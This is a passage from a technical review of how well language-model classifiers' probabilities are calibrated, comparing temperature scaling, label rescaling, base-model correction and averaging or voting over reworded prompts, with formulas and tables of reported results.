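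Kadavath and colleagues also tried versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that human raters prefer. These looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing the label scores by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three different tests. With two labels, that turns 0.90 into 0.71. A shared slope predicts that one number should work for several tests, as it did here. They called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive training might distort probabilities in ways that no temperature could repair.

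Calibration plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) show that GPT-4 was clearly worse calibrated after post-training. Its average accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions stayed the same, so post-training had changed its confidence much more than its accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report in arguing that developers damage calibration because they optimise accuracy and do not measure calibration. It also says that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which makes guessing the better strategy. This scoring matters less for classifiers, since they have to choose a label anyway.

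In the newest comparison, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models on MMLU, a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects. They ran each post-trained version twice, once with the same plain prompt as the base model and once in the chat format that marks the user's and the assistant's turns.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained | ECE, post-trained, chat format |
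|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 70% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 82% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 57% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Post-training raised ECE by 13 percentage points on average, and the chat format added almost 3 more. Brier scores got worse for every model, even though accuracy improved. In the chat format, Gemma 3 4B was right 58% of the time and had an ECE of 0.42. Its ECE would have been about the same if it had given every chosen answer a probability of 1.

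The degree of overconfidence varies widely between models, so dividing by the same slope won't correct them all. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) gives an early example, using questions from the American medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

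Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own earlier reply than when the user proposes it. The probability they assigned to the answer being correct was 16 points higher on average when it appeared as their own reply, and 8 points higher for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Anyone who asks a model to check its own label can therefore reduce the overconfidence, without retraining, by presenting the label as the user's suggestion.

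These results show overconfidence, but we can't tell from ECE whether a slope causes it. A sharper test is whether a single temperature removes it. *Calibration without Ground Truth* fitted temperatures on labelled data for three post-trained 8-billion-parameter models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. ECE fell from 0.13–0.25 to 0.03–0.05 in five of the six combinations of model and question set, but only from 0.17 to 0.11 in the sixth.

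These results fit the slope view well but do not prove it. Temperature scaling would also repair the calibration if random noise had pushed the log-odds up and down, as in the invented example where the true probability is always 0.5. Distinguishing the two explanations requires several prompts per input, and most of these studies used one prompt in each condition.

### Rescaling over the allowed labels

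Suppose a model gives 0.04 to "Positive", 0.01 to "Negative" and 0.95 to other tokens. Rescaling the two labels to sum to 1 turns them into 0.80 and 0.20 and discards the 0.95. The user sees a fairly confident classifier, although almost all of the probability went to neither label.

Whether 0.80 is too high depends on which other words received the remaining 0.95 of the probability. If it went to line breaks or to "The", it provides no evidence about the review, and the ratio of four to one is still the best estimate. If half went to words like "good" and half to words like "bad", Positive should have 0.04 + 0.475, or about 0.52. Rescaling creates overconfidence only when the probability on the other words is split more evenly between positive and negative than the probability on the label words.

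Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026), in *The Silent Vote*, argue that this is a main source of overconfidence in zero-shot classifiers. Holtzman and colleagues had blamed the same loss of synonyms for wrong answers. The proposed remedy looks at the 50 most likely tokens and measures how similar each is to each label, using the vectors that the model itself uses to represent tokens. Then it computes

weight of a token for a label = max(0, similarity − 0.8)

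score of a label = Σ (token's probability × its weight for that label)

and rescales the scores to sum to one. In the example, each label word has a similarity of 1 to itself and so a weight of 0.2. Suppose "bad" has a probability of 0.05 and a similarity of 0.9 to "Negative", which gives it a weight of 0.1. Positive then scores 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.008, and Negative scores 0.002 + 0.005 = 0.007. The label probability of Positive drops from 0.80 to 0.53.

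Badhe and colleagues tested this method on two small models, Qwen-3-1.7B and the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini. On GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments with 28 emotion labels, the method cut Qwen's ECE from 0.574 to 0.069. On Civil Comments, a toxic-language dataset, ECE fell from 0.482 to 0.108 for Qwen and from 0.395 to 0.092 for Phi. When human readers disagreed about whether a comment was toxic, ordinary rescaling often gave probabilities above 0.90, while the new method stayed close to the human average.

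The improvements are large, but they do not show that synonyms caused all of the overconfidence. A token that resembles both labels adds to both scores, which pulls the label probability towards the middle. That would lower the ECE of an overconfident model whatever the cause of its overconfidence. The experiments compared the method with ordinary rescaling, but a comparison with temperature scaling would have been more informative. Some of the gain comes from extra information, because AUC on Civil Comments rose from 0.784 to 0.882 for Qwen. With two classes, softening every probability by the same rule would not change the ranking of examples, so it would not change AUC.

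### When the label is not what the model would have written

Post-trained models often begin their answers with "Sure" or "Certainly", so a user who compares the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" at that position is comparing two words the model was unlikely to write there. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xinpeng Wang and colleagues, which found that first-token probabilities in post-trained models often don't match the answer the model then writes.

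Cook and Song measured how much this matters in classification. They let eleven post-trained models answer freely, then restricted the same models to the allowed labels and counted how often this turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. The prompts listed the labels and asked for nothing else.

For the eight models with about 4 billion parameters or more, neither kind of change affected more than 0.36% of items on any of the five datasets. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, did much worse. On a set of banking queries with 77 labels, forcing a label turned 11.6% of items from correct to incorrect and only 1.7% from incorrect to correct.

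Asking for the label in JSON, a structured data format, made the match less reliable. On five-way sentiment, forcing the label changed 7.5% of Qwen3 14B's answers from wrong to right and 8.9% from right to wrong. These changes affected about one item in six but lowered accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points.

These counts measure correctness and don't directly measure calibration, but they limit how much the mismatch can explain. Gemma 4 31B wrote an allowed label almost every time it answered freely in plain text, yet its label probabilities were among the most overconfident relative to its error rate. This is also evidence against rescaling as the main cause in larger models. If the allowed labels already hold 0.99 of the probability, rescaling can only raise a label's probability from 0.90 to about 0.91.

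### Reading a label after reasoning

Many models now reason at length before they answer. Once a model has written "so this review is negative", it gives the label "negative" a probability close to 1. That probability is conditional on reasoning that already states the label, so it does not measure how likely the model was to reach that conclusion.

Suppose a model reasons ten times about one review. Seven chains of reasoning end in Positive and three in Negative, and each gives its own label a probability of 0.99. Any single chain therefore gives Positive a probability of either 0.99 or 0.01, which hides the disagreement between chains. The average over all ten is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70.

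This is an argument about how such models work, and the experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues test a related quantity, the share of 50 sampled answers that agree. Across more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and response style, base models that answered immediately were nearly always well calibrated. Reasoning before answering worsened calibration on mathematics problems, but often by making models underconfident, contrary to the overconfidence view. On school mathematics, the most common answer was almost always right even though a sizeable share of the reasoning chains did not reach it, so the agreement between chains understated how likely that answer was to be correct.

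Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on school mathematics but overconfident on harder, competition-style problems. Nakkiran and colleagues explain this with their theory, in which a model must be able to predict its own answer before it starts reasoning in order to be well calibrated. It cannot do this on hard problems, which is why reasoning helps with them. They tested the theory on base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters by training a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, how often the model would give each answer. The model was better calibrated where the add-on succeeded.

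A classifier that reasons can therefore look nearly certain in every run and yet be underconfident when the user counts answers over many runs. Reasoning cannot explain the overconfidence of post-trained models in general, because the overconfidence also appeared when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues read the answer immediately and when Cook and Song switched reasoning off.

### How informative the probabilities remain

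Cook and Song provide the best evidence that these probabilities are not useless. They compared ways of extracting confidence on the same models and the same datasets, with 3 to 151 labels per dataset. The averages in the table exclude the two smallest Llama models. AUC again measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| How the user obtains the confidence | Accuracy | AUC | ECE | Brier score |
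|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every answer as certain | 0.724 | 0.500 | 0.276 | 0.276 |
| Draw ten answers and count agreement | 0.724 | 0.569 | 0.254 | 0.255 |
| Ask whether the answer is true, read the probability | 0.724 | 0.741 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| Ask for a percentage after the label | 0.722 | 0.658 | 0.212 | 0.231 |
| Ask for one of five verbal levels after the label | 0.723 | 0.636 | 0.150 | 0.202 |
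| Label probability, summing the tokens' log-probabilities | 0.723 | 0.764 | 0.223 | 0.232 |
| Label probability, averaging over tokens where labels diverge | 0.723 | 0.754 | 0.185 | 0.211 |

Plain label probabilities have only a slightly lower ECE than claiming certainty every time (0.192 against 0.199 for Gemma 4 31B). But Gemma's label probabilities had an AUC of 0.76, so the differences between them carried information about which answers were wrong. A steep slope would produce this pattern, because it pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1 without changing their order.

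The ECE figures do not show whether the models were overconfident or underconfident. However, averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens where labels diverge (last row of the table) lowered the average ECE from 0.223 to 0.185. This averaging divides a label's score by the number of such tokens, which is equivalent to temperature scaling when all labels have the same number. The lower ECE therefore suggests that the plain probabilities were too extreme.

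Models differ widely in how much softening they need. Averaging over every token in the label, including tokens already determined by earlier ones, softens the probabilities further. This reduced the ECE of the small Gemma 4 E2B from 0.329 to 0.217 but raised Qwen 3.5 9B's from 0.138 to 0.328. With the milder averaging, Qwen 3.5 9B had an ECE of 0.053 without labelled data, the lowest for any model and method in the comparison. A post-trained model can therefore come close to calibration, but nobody would have known in advance which averaging to choose.

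Jev, the commercial classifier, also shows that reinforcement learning need not damage calibration. Its developer trained it with a form of reinforcement learning aimed at calibrated decisions, and it had an ECE of 0.086 on these five datasets. Its Brier score was 0.134, compared with 0.140 for the best setting of Gemma 4 31B, the most accurate open model. The problem may therefore be what the reward measures. But Jev was overconfident on the empathy task, so this kind of training does not guarantee good probabilities on every task.

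### Borrowing calibration from the base model

If post-training causes the overconfidence, the base model's probabilities should still be better. *Calibration without Ground Truth* uses them to correct the post-trained model without any labels. The method runs both models on the same items and records each pair of probabilities. Assuming that the base model is calibrated, it finds which corrected probabilities for the post-trained model are consistent with those pairs, and chooses the ones closest to the originals. The correction can then be applied to new items without running the base model.

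In the paper's example, the stronger model forecasts 10% for half of the cases and 70% for the other half, while the reference always forecasts 50%. The stronger model's average is 40%, so the two cannot both be calibrated. Measured by the Brier score, the closest forecasts that average 50% are 20% and 80%. If the true average is 50%, switching to them lowers the stronger model's Brier score by 0.01, whatever the true probability in each half.

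The guarantee disappears when the two models' probabilities are consistent with both being calibrated. Suppose the stronger model assigns 90% to half of the cases and 10% to the other half, the true rates are 70% and 30%, and the reference again always assigns 50%. The stronger model is overconfident, but its average is also 50%, so comparing it with the reference doesn't reveal the error and the method changes nothing. The reference has to distinguish easy cases from hard ones to expose this kind of overconfidence.

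The paper applied the method to the three post-trained models from the temperature test, with the matching base models as references. MMLU-Redux is a revised version of MMLU, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge.

| Model | Test | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained | ECE, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU-Redux | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.035 |
| Qwen3-8B | CommonsenseQA | 0.061 | 0.136 | 0.064 |
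| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU-Redux | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.134 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CommonsenseQA | 0.036 | 0.210 | 0.105 |
| Ministral-3-8B | MMLU-Redux | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.022 |
| Ministral-3-8B | CommonsenseQA | 0.135 | 0.169 | 0.057 |

The correction kept the post-trained models' accuracy and halved or nearly halved their ECE in every case. It worked least well for Llama, where a single temperature fitted on labels reached ECEs of 0.036 and 0.047. The paper attributes this to Llama's base model, which assigned low confidence to an unusually large share of its answers and so provided poor information about the others.

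The guarantee also weakens as the reference becomes less calibrated, and the paper recommends checking the base model on a small labelled set if there is no other reason to trust it. This check is important for classification because base models have been found to be well calibrated mainly on questions with lettered options. GPT-3 with two film reviews in its prompt favoured Positive even when the input was "N/A".

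## The view that wording adds noise, which averaging removes

Suppose a model gives a review a Positive probability of 0.90 under one prompt and 0.30 under a reworded version with the same meaning. A user who ran only the first prompt would think the classifier was confident. Running both would show that the answer depends on the phrasing, so the user would trust it less, and the average of 0.60 reflects that doubt.

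On this view, much of the error comes from whatever differs between equivalent prompts, so the remedy is to run several and average their probabilities with equal weight. This requires neither labelled data nor access to the model's parameters, but K prompts take about K times as much compute per item. Averaging can cancel noise and offsets specific to individual prompts, but not an offset or slope that all the prompts share, although it generally pulls probabilities towards the middle.

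### The doubt that one prompt hides

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, propose a way to measure this hidden doubt. They treat the average over equivalent wordings as the model's answer to the meaning of a question, and split its variance into two parts:

total variance = average variance within a wording + variance between wordings

They apply this to free-text answers, but it is easier to follow with two labels, where the variance within a wording is p(1 − p). The prompt that returned 0.90 has a variance of 0.09 and the one that returned 0.30 has 0.21, so the average is 0.15. Both probabilities lie 0.30 from their mean, so the variance between wordings is also 0.09. The total variance is 0.24, the same as for a single probability of 0.60. Someone who ran only the first prompt would have found a variance of 0.09 and missed more than half of the uncertainty.

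The average over wordings describes how the model responds to a typical wording, but it doesn't measure how often that response is right. If every wording gives a label a probability of 0.95 and the label is right 70% of the time, the average is still 0.95. Disagreement between prompts is good evidence that a label is uncertain, but agreement is much weaker evidence that it is right.

### How to combine several prompts

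The user starts with K prompts that should all receive the same answer. They can differ in the instruction, the worked examples and their order, the label words, or the order of the options. Researchers write the prompts by hand, ask a model to reword the question, or assemble templates at random from interchangeable parts.

The next step is to run each item through all K prompts and combine the results. Suppose five prompts give Positive probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.35. The table shows the results of applying four rules from the experiments below.

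| Rule | Calculation | Probability of Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Probability average | Mean of all five | 0.72 |
| Vote share | Four of the five prompts choose Positive | 0.80 |
| Agreeing prompts only | Mean of the four that chose the winning label | 0.81 |
| Maximum | Highest value for Positive (0.95) and for Negative (0.65), rescaled to sum to one | 0.59 |

All four rules give Positive, but with confidence ranging from 0.59 to 0.81. The vote share is the only one that works without label probabilities, so it suits services that return only text.

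### Averaging with and without a temperature

The most informative experiment is small and tests averaging and temperature scaling separately and together. In *Calibrating Black Box LLMs with Prompt Variations*, Hua, Svegliato and colleagues drew 100 questions from each of nine multiple-choice sets and had text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model post-trained on human feedback, reword them. For example, "A frameshift mutation is created when" could become "The creation of frameshift mutation occurs when". They then averaged the model's probabilities for the answer options across the wordings.

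| Method | ECE | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 0.141 | 0.32 | 64% |
| Average over rewordings | 0.116 | 0.27 | 62% |
| One prompt with a temperature | 0.090 | 0.22 | 64% |
| Average with a temperature | 0.039 | 0.21 | 62% |

(ECE here groups the probabilities of all the answer options, not just the chosen one.)

Averaging alone lowered ECE by 18%, a temperature alone by 36%, and the two together by 72%. We would expect this pattern if the model's probabilities had both a wrong slope, which a temperature corrects, and noise, which averaging cancels. Averaging improved the Brier score less, lowering it only from 0.22 to 0.21 when rewordings were added to a model that already had a temperature.

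The ECE of 0.039 also understates the miscalibration, because it pools all 900 questions and lets overconfidence on one subject cancel underconfidence on another. The mean of the nine subjects' separate ECEs is 0.057 for the combination, against 0.089 for the temperature alone. On marketing questions, averaging made calibration worse, raising the ECE from an already low 0.037 with a single prompt to 0.047.

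Hua and colleagues do not report how many rewordings they used, or which questions they used to fit the temperature. If they fitted it on the test questions, the two rows with a temperature would look slightly too good. They call their experiments preliminary, and 100 questions per subject is a small sample for measuring ECE. Still, this is the best evidence that averaging can improve calibration beyond what a fitted temperature achieves.

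Others had already made less drastic changes to the prompt. In *Calibrating Language Models via Augmented Prompt Ensembles*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues reworded the template around the question or reordered the answer options. They report significantly better calibration for models trained to follow instructions. Hua and colleagues report that Portillo Wightman, Delucia and Dredze (2023) also varied the prompt this way and used the agreement between prompts as the measure of confidence.

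### Average, agreement or maximum

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*, compared three ways of combining the same prompts. They used Flan-T5-large, an instruction-following Google model with 783 million parameters, and four hand-written templates per task. In the few-shot tests, they added three worked examples to each prompt and varied both the examples and the template. The table gives each method's ECE for sentiment with five labels, hate speech with three, and party manifesto topics with eight.

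| Task | One prompt | Probability average | Agreeing prompts only | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, zero-shot | 0.142 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.078 |
| Sentiment, few-shot | 0.183 | 0.183 | 0.211 | 0.096 |
| Hate speech, zero-shot | 0.318 | 0.302 | 0.320 | 0.269 |
| Hate speech, few-shot | 0.271 | 0.237 | 0.278 | 0.160 |
| Manifestos, zero-shot | 0.432 | 0.335 | 0.437 | 0.262 |
| Manifestos, few-shot | 0.476 | 0.354 | 0.480 | 0.193 |

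On a fourth task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, no rule changed ECE by more than about 0.02.

The column for agreeing prompts supports the idea that disagreement carries information. The rule, which Li and colleagues call a majority vote, picks the label with the most support and averages only the prompts that chose it, rather than using the vote share as the confidence. Discarding the dissenting prompts removes the evidence of doubt, so confidence stays about as high as with one prompt. ECE barely improved in one of the six rows and got slightly worse in the other five.

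The probability average helped in five of the six rows, but usually by much less than the maximum did. With two labels, we can work out why the maximum has such a strong effect. If h is the highest probability that any prompt gives to Positive and l is the lowest, the combined probability is

0.5 + ((h + l)/2 − 0.5) / (1 + h − l)

In the example with five prompts, h is 0.95 and l is 0.35. Their midpoint, 0.65, is 0.15 above 0.5. Dividing that 0.15 by 1.60 gives 0.09, so the result is 0.59. The more the two most extreme prompts disagree, the closer the result moves to 0.5.

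Almost any method that pulls probabilities strongly towards the middle improves an overconfident model's calibration, so the low ECEs do not show that the maximum is a better measure of doubt. The same pull would make a calibrated model underconfident. Li and colleagues also attribute the rule's success to smoothing. The rule also depends on only the two most extreme prompts, so one badly written prompt can determine the result.

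The benefit of averaging also depends on what varies between the prompts. On the manifestos, averaging over different sets of worked examples lowered few-shot ECE only from 0.476 to 0.465, whereas averaging over templates lowered it to 0.366. On sentiment, averaging over examples helped slightly and averaging over templates did not. Users may therefore have to try several sources of variation to find one that helps.

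The ECEs in the table are possible, but I would not rely on their exact size, because Li and colleagues also report an impossible one. On SST-2, the film-review task with two labels, they give an accuracy of 94.7% and an ECE of 0.907 for a zero-shot prompt. With two labels, the chosen one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so ECE as usually defined cannot exceed about 0.53 at that accuracy. The log loss on the same task was only 0.15, which suggests that the probabilities were reasonable and the ECE calculation was faulty.

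Li and colleagues also fitted a temperature to a single prompt on the three tasks in the table, in both zero-shot and few-shot settings. This gave a lower ECE than the best combination of prompts in all six comparisons. ECE ranged from 0.063 to 0.080 with the fitted temperature and from 0.078 to 0.270 with the best combinations. They ran the temperature experiment with only one random seed, and the uncorrected models in the two sets of runs differed somewhat, but most of the gaps are too large for that to matter.

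Fitting the temperature requires labelled data that resemble the task. When Li and colleagues fitted it on manifesto data with unbalanced labels, ECE rose to 0.933 in all four of their settings, two of which involved further training. Identical values for such different models suggest that the fitting procedure failed, so the result is weak evidence of how harmful unbalanced labels usually are. Combining prompts avoids this risk because it requires no fitting. Li and colleagues note that one can also combine the prompts first and then correct the result, as Hua's group did.

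### Gains in accuracy

The evidence that averaging improves the choice of label is stronger. In *Mind Your Format*, Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) tested 21 models with up to 70 billion parameters on four classification tasks. They built templates from interchangeable parts, such as "sentiment:" or "It was" before the label, and a space or a line break between examples. For SST-2, this gave 216 possible templates.

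A template that works well for one model often works badly for another. Voronov and colleagues ranked 30 templates for each of 19 models. Few pairs of models shared seven or more of their ten best templates, even within the same family. The ranking also changed when they added worked examples or used a different method to choose the label. Anyone without labelled data therefore has no reliable way to pick a good template, which makes averaging several attractive.

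The next table shows mean accuracy with two worked examples in the prompt. The results in the last two columns also use contextual calibration, the prior correction by Zhao and colleagues.

| Model and task | One template | Average of five | One template, corrected | Average of five, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B, SST-2 | 65% | 74% | 71% | 89% |
| Llama 2 70B, SST-2 | 83% | 95% | 88% | 94% |
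| Llama 2 70B, TREC (question types) | 41% | 42% | 51% | 57% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, DBPedia (14 topics) | 56% | 64% | 85% | 95% |

On SST-2, all of the improvement for Llama 2 70B came from averaging. Averaging five templates also reduced the standard deviation of accuracy from 14 percentage points to 1. On DBPedia, the prior correction improved accuracy far more than averaging did, but averaging the corrected predictions still added 10 points. These results fit a model in which all templates share a preference for certain label words and each template also has its own error.

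For most models, accuracy stopped improving at four or five templates. With fewer, the average could do worse than a typical single template if one of them was bad. Counting votes also performed poorly when there were many classes. Voronov and colleagues do not explain why, but five votes spread over 14 topics can easily tie. Voting also ignores the label ranked second under each prompt, which may be the label ranked first under most of the others.

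These experiments measured only accuracy, so they don't show that the averaged probabilities are calibrated. Nor do the accuracy gains from a related method in *Self-Ensemble* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which changes the list of options but not the wording. In that paper, Llama-3-8B answered 92% of a set of science questions correctly when they had two options and 73% when they had eight. The method randomly splits the eight options into two groups of four, asks the model about each group, and repeats this 20 times. It then picks the option with the highest average probability.

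Accuracy on the questions with eight options rose to 81%, compared with 75% for vector scaling, which fits a multiplier and a constant for each option on labelled data. But Xu and colleagues average probabilities that sum to one within each group, so the averages sum to two across the eight options. In a group without the right answer, all the probability also goes to wrong options. The averages are useful for ranking the options, but a user would have to rescale them before reading them as probabilities, and the rescaled numbers may still be miscalibrated.

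### When a service returns only text

When a service returns only the model's answer, with no label probabilities, the user can reword the question several times and count how often each answer appears. Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, tested this with ten rewordings per question. If seven of the ten answers are "B", the prediction is B with a confidence of 0.70.

They compared four styles of rewording. The mildest replaced words with synonyms, two restructured the question, and the fourth added context. The model that answered the questions also wrote the rewordings, without seeing the answer options. Replacing words with synonyms and adding context worked best on average.

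The table shows results for ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult four-option school science questions. It compares the best style for each model with two ways of using the original question. One treats the model's answer as certain, and the other uses the label probabilities, which users of a text-only service cannot see. The Brier score here sums over all the options, so it can be as high as 2.

| Model | Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
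|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Treat the answer as certain | 74% | 0.258 | 0.517 | 0.500 |
| Mistral 7B | Label probability | 74% | 0.252 | 0.503 | 0.741 |
| Mistral 7B | Vote share over rewordings | 60% | 0.133 | 0.509 | 0.847 |
| Llama 2 7B | Treat the answer as certain | 48% | 0.517 | 1.034 | 0.500 |
| Llama 2 7B | Label probability | 48% | 0.362 | 0.853 | 0.621 |
| Llama 2 7B | Vote share over rewordings | 37% | 0.112 | 0.778 | 0.687 |
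| Llama 2 13B | Treat the answer as certain | 51% | 0.492 | 0.983 | 0.500 |
| Llama 2 13B | Label probability | 51% | 0.132 | 0.704 | 0.669 |
| Llama 2 13B | Vote share over rewordings | 45% | 0.084 | 0.714 | 0.721 |

The vote share has a much lower ECE than treating every answer as certain, but that baseline is easy to beat. Label probabilities are a harder comparison. Across three question sets and three models, the vote share had the lower ECE in eight of nine cases, but label probabilities had the better Brier score in seven, even though Yang and colleagues chose the rewording style that gave the vote share its best Brier score in each case. They did not correct the label probabilities with a temperature, and doing so would probably have widened the gap. Voting over rewordings is therefore a reasonable substitute when label probabilities are unavailable, but there is little reason to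 prefer it otherwise.

Much of the problem is the loss of accuracy, which reached 14 percentage points for Mistral 7B. Yang and colleagues suggest that some rewordings destroyed the meaning of the question. This may also explain part of the rise in AUC (here the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one), because a garbled question tends to produce both scattered votes and a wrong answer, which makes the error easy to flag. More rewordings improved ECE and AUC but slightly lowered accuracy, and the Brier score was best at about five rewordings.

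A user can avoid this loss by keeping the answer to the original question and using the rewordings only to estimate confidence. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, do this with robot instructions, where "pick up the coffee cup" might be reworded as "grab the mug". The robot acts on the original instruction, and averaging its confidence over the rewordings consistently reduced calibration error in simulated tasks.

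### What the votes estimate

Yang and colleagues also offer a theory of why vote shares can be calibrated. Suppose there are two options and L is the model's log-odds for its preferred answer on a typical wording. Each rewording adds random noise to L, and the model gives the preferred answer whenever the sum is above zero. If the noise follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one) with scale s, then with many rewordings

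vote share = 1 / (1 + e^(−L/s))

When s is 1, the right-hand side is the probability whose log-odds are L, so counting text answers recovers the label probability that the service does not reveal. In a check on Mistral 7B, the noise was roughly logistic.

Other values of s act like a temperature. With L = 2.2, the model's own probability is 0.90, but the vote share is 0.75 if s is 2 and 0.99 if s is 0.5. Stronger rewordings therefore lower the confidence, whether or not the model was overconfident. Even when s is 1, the votes reproduce the model's own probability, including any error in its slope or offset.

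Somebody therefore has to choose how strongly to reword the questions. Yang and colleagues generally did so by balancing accuracy against calibration. This requires questions with known answers, so the method depends more on labelled data than it first appears to.

### Rewording or asking again

Asking the same question repeatedly can also reveal a model's uncertainty, because most services add some randomness when they generate text. To test whether rewording the question adds anything beyond repetition, Cox and colleagues fixed the number of answers per question and varied the number of wordings. They used 1,000 questions from each of two factual datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, with free-text answers, and measured uncertainty by how widely the answers differed in meaning. They call their results calibration but report AUC, which measures how well uncertainty separates right answers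 from wrong ones, not whether answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

When GPT-3.5 answered each TriviaQA question 12 times, AUC was 0.835 with one wording and 0.874 with four wordings used three times each. Six answers from six wordings reached 0.849, so they were more informative than 12 answers from one wording. On Natural Questions, spreading 12 answers over six wordings raised AUC from 0.692 to 0.720. Cox and colleagues also tried adding irrelevant tokens and changing the general instructions, but rewording the question helped most and did not lower accuracy.

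The results by Yang and colleagues are less favourable to rewording. Repeatedly sampling answers to the original question gave a better Brier score than the best style of rewording in five of nine cases. The difference may be due to the quality of their rewordings, which often lowered accuracy. If so, a user should check that the rewordings still ask the same question before counting the answers.

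Cox and colleagues also compared the base version of Llama 2 7B with its post-trained chat version. Spreading 12 answers over six wordings raised the chat model's AUC from 0.792 to 0.836 on TriviaQA and from 0.681 to 0.731 on Natural Questions. The base model gained less than 0.01 on both datasets. They conclude that post-training makes models depend more on exact wording, which would link this kind of noise to post-trained models' overconfidence.

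The base model was also sensitive to wording. Cox and colleagues estimate that, with two wordings and six answers to each, 17% of the variance would fall between wordings by chance alone. On TriviaQA, the share was 34% for the base model and 38% for the chat model. Both shares are well above chance and close to each other. Yet adding wordings improved AUC only for the chat model, so we cannot predict how much averaging will help from a model's sensitivity to wording alone.

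### Whether newer models need it

All of these experiments on text used models from 2024 or earlier, so the gains may be different today. The order of the examples still affects newer models, as Wang and colleagues found, but shuffling the answer options hardly affected GPT-5's accuracy on the LSAT. Neither experiment reworded the question, so both are only indirect evidence about wording.

Weng and colleagues varied the wording of their prompts in 2026, and even the average over all 15 was far from calibrated on both safety benchmarks.

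## What averaging and voting can do to a probability

The straight-line model of a prompt's errors explains why an average of many prompts can still be badly calibrated, as it was for Weng and colleagues. If we average the log-odds from K prompts, the model becomes

mean log-odds = slope × true log-odds + shared offset + mean prompt offset + mean noise

Only the last two terms can shrink as K grows, and only as far as the errors of different prompts cancel. Averaging probabilities instead of log-odds also makes the result less extreme when the prompts disagree, which often helps an overconfident model but makes a calibrated one underconfident.

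### What averaging guarantees

Suppose K prompts give an item probabilities p₁ to p_K of being positive, with mean p̄. Let y be 1 if the item is positive and 0 if it is negative. Then

(p̄ − y)² = mean of (p_k − y)² − mean of (p_k − p̄)²

The Brier score of the averaged probability equals the prompts' mean Brier score minus the mean squared deviation of their probabilities from that average. Let p_k be the probability from prompt k, p̄ the average over prompts, and y the true label (0 or 1). The result follows from writing p_k − y as (p_k − p̄) + (p̄ − y), squaring it and averaging over the prompts. The cross term vanishes because the deviations from the mean sum to zero.

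*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) traces this result to a 1994 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby. Wood and colleagues complain that people often cite the result to explain why every kind of ensemble (a group of combined predictors) works, although it covers only squared error and the plain average.

The five prompts from the previous section gave Positive probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.35, which have an average of 0.72 and a variance of 0.049. If the review is positive, the prompts have a mean Brier score of 0.127, and the averaged probability has a score of 0.078. If the review is negative, the scores are 0.567 and 0.518. Averaging lowers the score by the variance in both cases, so a user can calculate the improvement without knowing the right label. Without the label, she cannot tell whether the score improved from 0.127 or from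 0.567.

In *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, Krüger (2026) proves the same identity for any number of classes and writes the spread as a sum over pairs of forecasts. This sum shows how the gain grows with the number of prompts. If the prompts all come from the same pool, K of them capture on average 1 − 1/K of the gain from an unlimited number. Two prompts capture half of it, five capture 80% and twenty capture 95%. Voronov and colleagues likewise found that accuracy stopped improving at four or five templates, although the formula applies to Brier scores rather than accuracy.

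A similar guarantee holds for log loss, but the gain depends on the outcome. The average's log loss is never higher than the prompts' mean log loss, because the negative logarithm is convex. For the same five prompts, averaging lowers log loss from a mean of 0.388 to 0.329 if the review is positive, and from a mean of 1.651 to 1.273 if it is negative.

Both guarantees compare the average with the typical prompt, but the best prompt may be much better. Suppose half of the items have a true probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1. One prompt gives these probabilities exactly, and four others always give 0.5. The good prompt has a Brier score of 0.090. Averaging all five prompts gives 0.58 or 0.42, with a Brier score of 0.192, only a little better than the prompts' mean score of 0.218. The average scores better than the best prompt only if the spread is larger than the gap between the mean and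 best scores.

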